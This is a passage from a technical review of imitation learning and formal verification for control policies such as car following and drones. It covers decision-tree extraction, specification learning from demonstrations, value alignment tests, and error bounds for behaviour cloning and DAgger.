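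The guarantee doesn't cover the policies in their experiments, because the verifier there was a falsifier, which searches for failures but can't prove there are none. It ran a million simulations from random starting states and a thousand targeted searches. If it found no failures, the researchers called the policy "likely correct". A million independent successes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three starting states in a million fail.

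The experiments do show the value of choosing demonstrations by counterexample. The two tasks were to return a car to the middle of its lane and to stabilise a model of a small flying wing. Ordinary linear regression failed on both, even with demonstrations from up to 1,000 starting states, whereas the loop found a policy for the wing with 46 demonstrations. The choice of functions also mattered. Without sine and cosine terms, the loop stopped after 20 rounds with no solution for the wing.

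The demonstrator was a model predictive controller, which the researchers tuned by trial and error until it worked from sampled starting states. A mistake in the demonstrator can keep the loop from finding a good policy, but a sound verifier still won't accept a bad one. A person could replace the controller only by judging which actions are acceptable in whatever states the loop selects.

### When does a proof about the copy cover the original?

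In the simplified Pong, the tree lost from the failing position but the original network did not, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network lost from other positions. A copy and its original can each have faults that the other lacks.

The simplest solution is to run the tree and discard the network. Another is to convert the network into a tree that computes the same function, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does, so that a proof about one covers the other. This is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the tree may need a leaf for every linear piece.

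An engineer can also bound the difference between the network's output and the tree's, as in the benchmark with the taxiing aircraft. If a verifier proves that the network's acceleration is always within 0.2 m/s² of the tree's, a proof about the tree that allows for that error also applies to the network. This doesn't help when the policy chooses from a list such as "brake" and "accelerate", because two policies that disagree then take entirely different actions.

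For policies of that kind, researchers usually report fidelity, the share of decisions on which the tree and the network agree. If disagreements fell at random, a tree with 98 per cent fidelity would match the network throughout a 200-step run less than 2 per cent of the time. Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, therefore count the steps before the first disagreement. On a cart-pole task, trees from VIPER and DAgger disagreed with the network much more often than trees from plain behaviour cloning, with peaks in the first 20 steps. VIPER's weights favour reward, so it gains little by matching the network where every action is about equally good. In a similar comparison, Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger's copies earned more reward than cloned ones. A tree that performs better can therefore be less useful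 for proving properties of the original network.

Abdelzad and colleagues propose training the tree only on the part of each run up to the first disagreement. On three standard tasks, this gave longer matching runs than cloning, typically with smaller trees. In Pong, the cloned trees diverged almost immediately. No tree could match the network fully in that game, because different images can produce the same seven numbers. The match lengths are averages over at least 10,000 simulated runs, and a long average doesn't prove that every run matches for even ten steps. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar problem in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the success rate of VIPER's explanations fell to about 40 per cent on one task. Their method adds a penalty for disagreeing with the network.

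Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry results over from decision trees to networks trained by reinforcement learning to control teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. On held-out data, the trees matched 97.9 per cent of the networks' decisions when they used hand-designed features and 78.2 per cent when they used raw observations. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and the model met 16 of 18 requirements. They then estimated some of the same probabilities for the networks by simulating 10,000 episodes.

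| Outcome, five drones | Required | Calculated for the tree model | Measured for the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All targets captured | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The last column is a statistical estimate. Farooq and Iqbal also derived a worst-case bound, which adds the 2.1 per cent disagreement rate once for each step:

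$$p_{\text{network}} \;\leq\; 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \;\approx\; 4.2.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the collision risk, as the researchers acknowledge. Guaranteeing a risk below 1 per cent in this way would require the tree and the network to disagree on no more than about one decision in 28,600. The validation set contained 20,000 decisions, too few to establish a disagreement rate that low.

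The calculation for the trees is also an approximation. It uses average behaviour, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, for each drone's neighbours, and the researchers don't claim that the results are conservative. For seven drones, they say that the total would still be well below the 1 per cent limit after adding the worst-case error from these estimates, but they put that error at 1.68 percentage points, which is above the limit on its own.

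### What extraction loses

On simple tasks, extracted policies lose little performance. Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 simplified copies of networks and found that they almost always matched the originals on classic control problems such as cart-pole. On simulated robots and Atari games, the copies fell short on average. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) limited its trees to 1,024 leaves. A tree for the half-cheetah scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and one for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 against 3,917. On a lunar-landing task, however, the tree outscored the network, 233 to 149.

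Pruning a tree can easily remove branches that handle rare cases. Ringer and Tokic remove the least-visited nodes first, but found some of these are crucial for performance. Their program therefore tests the pruned tree and rejects a cut if the average reward drops too far. The average may still barely change when a cut removes a branch that a car needs once in 100,000 journeys, so an engineer would have to verify the tree again after pruning.

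Large trees also stop being readable. The drone trees have about 1,800 splits each, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. Following one decision through such a tree takes at most 15 comparisons, but understanding the whole policy means reading thousands of nodes. Kohler and colleagues note that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. A solver can still check a tree too large for anyone to read, but only against the requirements someone has written down. A person reading a small tree might notice a dangerous rule that no requirement covers.

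## Can the specification itself be learned from demonstrations?

For many tasks, nobody has written down the requirements that a solver would check. The recordings used to train the policy might also supply those requirements. An engineer would infer what the human drivers were trying to do, turn that into a specification and prove that the policy meets it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification. It can be learned from good and possibly bad examples, or a person can state it as a formula, in structured English or through a graphical interface.

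### Many rewards explain the same driving

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the driver's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward $R$ for each step. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

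where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from $R$ and looks for the policy with the highest value. The inverse problem starts from the expert's policy and looks for a reward that makes it optimal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards qualify. If there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, the condition is

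$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of transition probabilities under the expert's action and under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state. The condition requires the expert's action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition whatever the expert does, because every action is then equally good.

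Excluding the zero reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the recordings show a driver who always keeps 30 metres behind a leader travelling at a steady 25 m/s. Each reward in the table has a maximum of zero and equals zero at every recorded moment, so the driver is optimal under all of them. The last column shows what the best policy for each reward does if the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², assuming the follower can brake just as hard.

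| Reward at each moment | Apparent goal | When the leader brakes |
|---|---|---|
| $-(g - 30)^2$ | Keep 30 metres | Brakes equally hard and stops 30 metres behind |
| $-(g - 1.2v)^2$ | Keep 1.2 seconds | Brakes slightly later and ends up almost touching the leader |
| $-a^2$ | Avoid braking and accelerating | Holds its speed and hits the leader after 2.7 seconds, closing at 22 m/s |
| $0$ | None | Anything |

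Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, but the choice among the remaining rewards is based on this rule of thumb, not on the expert's demonstrations.

More varied recordings would help because, for example, a driver who wants a 30-metre gap behaves differently in slower traffic from one who wants a 1.2-second gap. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the remaining ambiguity is harmless under the standard models of behaviour if the learned reward is used only in the environment it came from. This isn't guaranteed in a new environment. Their analysis also assumes that the driver's complete policy is known, including what the driver would do in an emergency, which a recording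 of calm traffic doesn't contain. They also found that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want unless the observer knows how they make decisions. A driver who keeps 25 metres may prefer that distance, or may want 48 metres and misjudge it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into a policy, so $p(R) = \pi$. Even if the observer knows $\pi$ in every situation, every possible reward fits, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

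Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help choose among the many that fit. One of the simplest explanations is that the driver wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. Another is that the driver's only goal at each moment is to do whatever they actually do. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, with both the reward and the planner reversed. For example, a driver who tries to avoid crashes and usually succeeds looks exactly like one who tries to crash and usually fails.

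Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but their argument is mostly qualitative and they state the claim as a conjecture. The proof that every reward fits every policy doesn't depend on it. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't provide. People make such assumptions whenever they recognise someone else's mistake. An engineer who wants a specification from recorded driving has to make them too, even with more recordings.

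### Adding a safety requirement to apprenticeship learning

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) supply the safety requirement separately and learn the rest from the expert. They build on apprenticeship learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the resulting policy accumulates roughly the same feature totals as the expert.

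Their first example is an agent crossing an 8-by-8 grid that has some unsafe cells. At each step, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of moving at random. The expert's policy is optimal for a hidden reward, but has a 24.6 per cent probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations of this policy, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The demonstrations must have been selected, since about a quarter of all runs would have entered one. Ordinary apprenticeship learning treated the unsafe cells like their neighbours, and the policy it learned had an 82.6 per cent probability of entering one.

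Zhou and Li write the requirement in a logic for probabilities called PCTL. A limit of 20 per cent reads

$$P_{\leq 0.2}\,\big[\text{true}\; \mathbf{U}^{\leq 64}\; \text{unsafe}\big],$$

which means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most 0.2. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy that meets the requirement, such as one that never leaves the first cell, and learn another by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
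2. Use the model checker PRISM to calculate the new policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state.
3. If the policy meets the requirement, add it to the list of safe policies. If it doesn't, generate a counterexample, which is a set of paths to unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
4. Choose new reward weights $\omega$, compute the best policy for them and return to step 2.

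The weights in step 4 maximise the smallest value, over the safe policies and counterexamples found so far, of

$$\omega \cdot \big[k\,(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)\,(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_{cex})\big].$$

Each $\mu$ lists the expected feature totals for the expert ($E$), a safe policy ($\pi$ or $\tilde\pi$) or a counterexample ($cex$). The first term pulls the next policy towards the expert, and the second pushes it away from the counterexamples. The algorithm lowers $k$ after a failed check, to give safety more weight, and resets it to 1 after a success. It stops when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or when lowering $k$ further makes no difference.

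Zhou and Li proved that the final policy always meets the requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the initial safe policy, which the algorithm returns in the worst case. On the grid, the algorithm reached a risk of 19.0 per cent under a 20 per cent limit and 4.2 per cent under a 5 per cent limit. Both risks are lower than the expert's, so the learner can be safer than the expert if the requirement comes from a source other than the demonstrations.

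They also tested the method on two standard control tasks, with 2,000 safe demonstrations for each. In cart-pole, the goal is to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps without tilting it too far while the cart is off-centre. In mountain-car, the goal is to reach a hilltop within 66 steps without speeding near either edge.

| Task | Risk limit | Risk of learned policy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
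| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | None | 49.1% | 165 |
| Cart-pole | 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Cart-pole | 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Mountain-car (fewer steps are better) | None | 69.2% | 54 |
| Mountain-car | 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| Mountain-car | 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| Mountain-car | 20% | 4.9% | Never reaches the top |

Zhou and Li treated the equations of motion for these two tasks as unknown and built a model from sampled data. The risks are probabilities in that model, so the guarantee covers the model and not the simulator. The method also has to enumerate the states. One round took about 1.4 seconds for a grid of 64 states and nearly a minute for 4,096, the largest grid they tried.

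### Searching for a formula

A verifier needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but a reward only ranks behaviours. Manganaris and colleagues add that rewards and demonstrations can't concisely define tasks with several stages or time conditions. Specification mining therefore searches directly for a temporal-logic formula. The standard problem is to find the smallest formula that is true of every recording labelled acceptable and false of every recording labelled unacceptable. Constraint mining is a narrower search for limits that the expert seems to respect, such as a minimum gap.

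Many programs use a SAT solver for the search, which decides whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Some variables describe the formula, for example whether its third symbol is "always". Others represent whether each part of the formula holds at each moment of each recording. If no formula of a given size fits, the program tries the next size.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) cites a proof by Bordais, Neider and Roy that learning such formulas is NP-hard. The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with the size allowed. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), Roy and Huang generated up to 5.1 million formulas of size eight or less, using three yes-or-no observations per moment. When they allowed size nine, one run generated 31.4 million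 and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

Ordinary driving data makes the problem worse because it has no examples labelled unacceptable. The shortest formula that fits a set of acceptable recordings is "true", which allows everything, so a preference for short formulas pushes the search towards it. A preference for strict formulas pushes the search towards the strictest one, a list of the recordings themselves, which forbids everything else, including a harmless drive that differs by a centimetre.

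An engineer can narrow the search by fixing the form of the rule, for example $\Box\,(g \geq d)$, and learning only the distance $d$. If the smallest gap in an acceptable recording is 30 metres, $d$ can't be more than 30. If the smallest gap in an unacceptable recording is 12 metres, $d$ must be more than 12. Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*, use the fact that each example limits the value from one side to speed up a search for driving patterns in traffic video. Acceptable recordings alone give only the upper limit. Choosing the strictest value then sets $d$ to the smallest recorded gap, which more acceptable recordings can lower but never raise. A single lapse to 8 metres would lower the requirement to 8 metres for every driver.

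Labelled failures don't guarantee the right formula either, especially if the recordings contain errors. Fahim and colleagues consider recordings in which a sensor may have misreported up to $k$ observations. For each recording, their program lists every version that differs in at most $k$ places, and the formula has to fit at least one of them. It can also leave a set fraction of recordings unexplained. In one test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four trials, the program instead learned

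$$\Box\,(\text{air conditioning on} \Rightarrow \text{occupied}).$$

A controller that never switches the air conditioning on satisfies this formula but breaks the true rule whenever someone is in a hot room. In another test, the true rule was "$x_0$ never happens", but the method learned "$x_0$ doesn't happen at the first moment". Fahim and colleagues report that their formulas were generally closer to the true rules than those of an earlier method, but they call the results preliminary. None of the ten formulas in their two sets of tests is equivalent to the rule that generated the data.

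### Asking about the cases that matter

Roy and Huang obtain better labels by choosing which examples to ask about. Their program keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the answers so far. It picks two of them, finds a run that satisfies only one, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Suppose the remaining candidates for the car are "always at least 30 metres" and "always at least 1.2 seconds". A run at a steady 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres breaks the first and satisfies the second, so the user's answer eliminates one of them.

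With a thorough search, the program found a correct formula for each of its 36 targets in every run. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in four simulated environments. Both averages include ten initial examples. Users could also give hints in plain language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 per cent, but when the program used a wrong hint to discard formulas, its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

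The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. The experiments also assumed that the formula's size was known to within one symbol. A human teacher would sometimes be unsure or inconsistent, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work.

### The circularity argument

Suppose the search works perfectly and produces a clear formula that fits all the recordings. There is still a reason to doubt a proof based on it:

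1. An engineer infers the specification from the expert's recordings alone, treating what the expert did as acceptable.
2. The expert habitually makes some error, such as following at 25 metres when 48 would be safe, so the recordings contain it.
3. The inferred specification therefore permits the error.
4. A proof shows only that the policy never breaks the specification.
5. A policy that copies the error can therefore pass, and the proof can't expose it.

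The argument is sound, but such a proof still has some value. Checking against a learned rule of "at least 25 metres" would catch a network that does worse than its expert, for example by accelerating in some rare situation and closing to 5 metres. It would not reveal where the expert's own behaviour is unsafe.

Noise models challenge the assumption that everything the expert did is acceptable. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

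$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If drivers choose a long gap 95 per cent of the time and a short one 5 per cent, the model assigns the long gap a higher value, by about $2.9/\beta$, and counts the short gaps as mistakes. If the percentages are reversed, the short gap gets the higher value by the same amount. The method therefore corrects for occasional errors, but it also makes common habits part of the learned goal.

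A Bayesian approach, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, combines the expert's actions with prior knowledge to give a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. An engineer could then check the policy against several plausible rewards. But a prior belief that drivers want safe gaps is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and recordings of tailgating can't confirm it.

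Human review is more promising for habits. Someone who reads $\Box\,(g \geq 25)$ and knows the German rule of thumb will see that 25 metres is too short at 100 km/h. The correction comes from the reviewer's knowledge, so it works only if the reviewer understands the formula and doesn't share the habit. Roy and Huang note that formalising behaviour in temporal logic is error-prone, especially for non-experts. A hurried reviewer could easily accept the reversed air-conditioning rule or fail to notice a missing "always".

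Negative examples can exclude behaviour that the expert's recordings would permit, but someone has to decide what counts as negative. Experts rarely demonstrate failures, since a failure may wreck the car. A simulator can generate crashes safely, and everyone would label those unacceptable. But labelling a 25-metre gap as unacceptable when no crash occurred requires a standard that the expert didn't follow.

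An outside rule avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on what the expert did. This is why the policy of Zhou and Li's own expert could fail their 20 per cent limit. But somebody has to choose the limit, the rule covers only what its writer thought of, and it may be too strict for the task, as the mountain-car result shows.

Recordings of people are still useful for modelling other road users, because the model should include their errors. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, used real driving data to estimate what a nearby human driver might do while an automated car changes lanes. The requirement for the automated car was not learned from this data. A falsifier searched for behaviour by the other driver that would make the automated car violate the requirement, and these cases served as negative examples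 for setting bounds on plausible behaviour. The bounds had to include every recorded action, however inconsiderate. The check relied on a falsifier, so it was not a proof, but it didn't treat human driving as a standard to meet.

### Testing for a match with human intent

Instead of deriving a specification, an engineer can test directly whether a learned reward matches what a person wants. Two rewards can be numerically close and still favour very different behaviour, so comparing their values isn't enough. Skalse and Abate developed distance measures that give upper and lower bounds on how much worse a policy could perform if it optimises one reward when the other is correct. Using these measures requires knowing the correct reward, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real driver.

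Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something more like a driving test, with a few questions that establish whether an agent shares a person's values. For example, suppose that the person and the agent both care only about travel time and time spent too close to the car ahead. Suppose also that, in a given environment, the person's preferred way of driving is best for anyone who considers one second too close as bad as a delay of between 5 and 20 seconds. Two questions are then enough, because an agent that would refuse to spend one second too close to save 5 seconds, but would agree to do so to save 20, must weigh closeness against delay within that range. The way of driving it considers best is therefore also best by the person's values.

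In this case the test is a proof, but it relies on strong assumptions. The person and the agent must care about the same features, the person must know how they weigh those features against each other, and the agent must answer truthfully and always act optimally for its reward. The test also only measures agreement with that person, so an agent that tailgates will pass if the person is comfortable with tailgating.

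Without such assumptions, testing can only cover a sample of runs. In Roy and Huang's framework, if a learned formula agrees with the user on 60 random runs, one can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on at most about 5 per cent of such runs. In the simulated environments, a less thorough search, which compared the current formula with only three others in each round, produced 135 wrong formulas. Testing on 60 random runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed only 21, because the situations in which the formulas were wrong hardly ever came up by chance.

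A cloned policy is harder to test than a reward because it doesn't choose actions by maximising a reward. A network trained by behaviour cloning could answer both questions about time and distance correctly and still tailgate in a third situation.

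## How closely is an imitator guaranteed to follow its expert?

Some theorems about imitation use the expert's behaviour as the reference instead of a specification. They bound how much worse than the expert the imitator can do, by any measure of performance within broad limits. If a driver keeps safe distances and a policy provably stays close enough to that driver's behaviour, the policy is safe too. How close it has to stay depends on what happens after its first mistake.

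### Why mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound. Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the gap is too short and 0 otherwise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate, meaning the share of moments on the expert's own drives at which the policy would choose a different action. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

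$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the policy visits exactly the states the expert would have visited until it makes its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most the policy's error rate at that step, and these rates add up to $T\varepsilon$ over the whole drive. After the mistake, the car may be in a situation that no recording covers, so the proof uses the maximum cost of 1 for every remaining step. There are at most $T$ of these steps, so mistakes add at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$ to the expected cost.

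Ten seconds of car following at ten decisions a second gives $T = 100$. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10 units. If each mistake added one unit and had no later effects, the extra cost would be only 0.1 units. For a 100-second drive, the bound is 1,000 units, the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

The quadratic growth can actually occur and isn't just a result of pessimistic assumptions in the proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each symbol of a sequence from its own prediction of the one before. With only two symbols, one mistake can make every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 0.001, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 wrong predictions in 100 steps,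 compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous symbol.

A car usually drifts into unfamiliar situations more gradually, for example through slightly late braking. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a sharper version, in which the policy's inputs include its own previous action. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the policy learns that "brake" follows "brake". It predicts the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road a single mistaken "brake" leads to another. Plain behaviour cloning still gave excellent results in the paper's experiments, so the worst case, though possible, isn't typical of every task. The paper calls for new benchmarks that capture the problems seen in robotics.

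### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, the method behind the first steps of VIPER, reduces this drift by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches and retraining on the answers. Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for a policy trained this way. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

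$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon.$$

We can see why by starting with a drive in which the expert makes every decision, then handing decisions to the learner one at a time, from first to last. Each handover changes one decision, in a state the learner has reached, and raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake there. After $T$ handovers, the learner makes every decision. If $u$ is 5, the expected cost of the ten-second drive is at most 0.5 units above the expert's, instead of 10.

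The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If the learner brakes half a second late at a comfortable distance, an expert driver who takes over soon restores the usual gap, so $u$ is small. But if the car is at the last point where full braking still avoids a collision, one wrong decision makes the crash unavoidable. If a crash costs 1 at every remaining step, $u$ may be nearly as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

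DAgger's guarantee also depends on how well the best single policy fits all the states visited during training. If no available policy fits them well, the error rate $\varepsilon$ stays large. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights. When each round has only a few drives, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with $T^2$.

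### When the expert is a human driver

A human expert may have to provide these answers in a moving car that a half-trained policy is steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this is dangerous and also makes the data worse. In DAgger's simplest form, the person turns the wheel but the car follows the policy, so the person never feels the effect of their own steering. In another version, control switches at random between the two, which feels to the person something like a delay in the controls. People react to this by changing how they drive, often overcorrecting, and the policy then learns from driving they wouldn't normally do.

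In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until a human expert judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The expert then steers back to safety without interruption, and only this recovery goes into the training data. HG-DAgger also trains several networks and measures how much they disagree. It records this disagreement whenever the expert takes over, and uses the average of the last quarter of the records as a threshold above which the policy is likely to perform badly.

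Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each policy started from 10,000 recorded human actions and received about 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger had fewer collisions and left the road less often than DAgger or behaviour cloning, but the comparison used only eight arrangements of obstacles. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy controlled the car more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had degraded the human's labels. They also ran the experiment with a real car, a safety driver and simulated obstacles.

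DAgger's theorem doesn't directly cover this safer procedure. The theorem assumes that an expert labels the states the learner visits, but HG-DAgger collects labels only after a person notices a problem, so mistakes that look harmless to that person go uncorrected. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

### When a longer drive costs nothing extra

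*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that seems to contradict the quadratic bound. Under certain conditions, behaviour cloning needn't get worse as the task gets longer, even without further questions to the expert. One condition is that the policy minimises the log loss, which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. The sum of this loss over a whole recording measures how unlikely the policy is to reproduce all of the expert's actions.

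A simplified case shows how the length can drop out. Suppose the expert is one of $N$ candidate policies, none of which acts randomly, and the learner picks any candidate that matches the expert at every step of $n$ recorded drives. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction $\eta$ of drives has a chance of at most $(1-\eta)^n$ of matching all the recordings. It follows that, with confidence $1 - \delta$, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most a fraction

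$$\eta = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

of new drives. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 0.17 per cent. The formula doesn't contain $T$, so it is the same for recordings of ten seconds or ten minutes, as long as the new drives are equally long. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, the extra cost is also at most 0.17 per cent.

The quadratic bound is still correct. It holds the error rate per decision fixed, so a longer drive contains more mistakes. The simplified argument instead holds the number of complete recordings fixed, and longer recordings also contain more decisions to learn from.

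Both results require a policy that usually chooses exactly the expert's action. This is reasonable if the actions are words or moves in a board game, but an acceleration can be any number in a range. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² and the policy at 1.0001, the two actions differ, and the moment counts as a full mistake in $\varepsilon$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for one simple class of functions, $n$ perfect samples are enough to bring the average error down to about $1/n$, but the learned value still equals the true one with probability zero. The error rate is then 1, and the quadratic bound is useless. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

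### Small errors that grow exponentially

With continuous actions, the size of an error matters, and so does whether it grows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a smooth imitator, meaning one whose actions change gradually with the state, can fail badly even under favourable conditions. They assume that the expert is also smooth and never acts randomly, and that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.

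The core of their proof is a pair of worlds that look identical in the recordings. Each has two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two controls, $p$ and $q$. With one choice of numbers, the next state is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{world 1:}\quad & x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + p, && y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + q,\\ \text{world 2:}\quad & x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + p, && y' = 0.2y + q.\end{aligned}$$

With both controls at zero, either world settles by itself. In the recordings, $x$ is always zero, and the expert sets $p = -0.6y$ and $q = 0$. The recordings therefore don't show how the expert would respond to a nonzero $x$. In world 1 the expert would add $-1.4x$ to $p$, and in world 2 it would add $0.9x$.

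An imitator that copies the recorded behaviour also has to add some response $ax$, but it doesn't know which world it is in. Each step multiplies an error in $x$ by $1.4 + a$ in world 1 and by $-0.9 + a$ in world 2. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which gives 1.15 and −1.15, so an error of 0.001 grows to more than 1 after 50 steps. Setting both controls to zero would have been safe, because in world 1 the $0.6y$ term helps bring $x$ back. But the expert's recorded action cancels that term, so copying the expert removes the world's own stability.

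The full theorem adds a nonlinear part to the task so that the imitator can't avoid a small initial error. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the error on the expert's states that a good algorithm can reach with $n$ recordings, up to a constant factor. For every algorithm that returns a smooth policy, some world in the family makes the expected extra cost at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1.05^T\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

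where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy's actions change and how sharply they curve. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The policy may add random noise to its actions, but only if the noise is the same in every state. The result covers inverse reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, provided that the learner can't experiment in the world or question the expert further.

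This doesn't contradict Foster's result, because here no amount of data makes the imitator's actions exactly equal to the expert's. It also doesn't mean that every cloned policy fails, because the theorem is about the worst world in the family. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the problem:

- If the learner knows the equations of motion, it can consider only policies that keep the system stable.
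- If the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states, behaviour cloning works, and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. The expert must still keep the system stable, and both policies must be smooth.
- A policy can commit to several actions at a time, which is known as action chunking, or vary its randomness with the state. Their proof then no longer applies.

In simulations of the difficult system, a standard network trained on squared error did worse over time even though its error on held-out recordings kept falling during training. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action in several steps, did better, and action chunking helped further. Random actions eventually beat every learned policy because the system's own stability kept the errors from accumulating.

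If the system is unstable when nobody controls it, complex policies don't help in general. For systems with enough state variables, the researchers prove that the worst-case error can double at every step, up to a limit, whatever kind of policy the algorithm returns. Recordings of a program that balances something perfectly are therefore poor training data, because they contain no corrections. Recordings of people may be more informative because people wobble, although the theorem about widely spread data assumes an expert that doesn't act randomly.

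### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The theorems so far assume that the learner can start again after a failed run. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its imitator must learn while acting, in a single run, but it can hand any decision to the human demonstrator.

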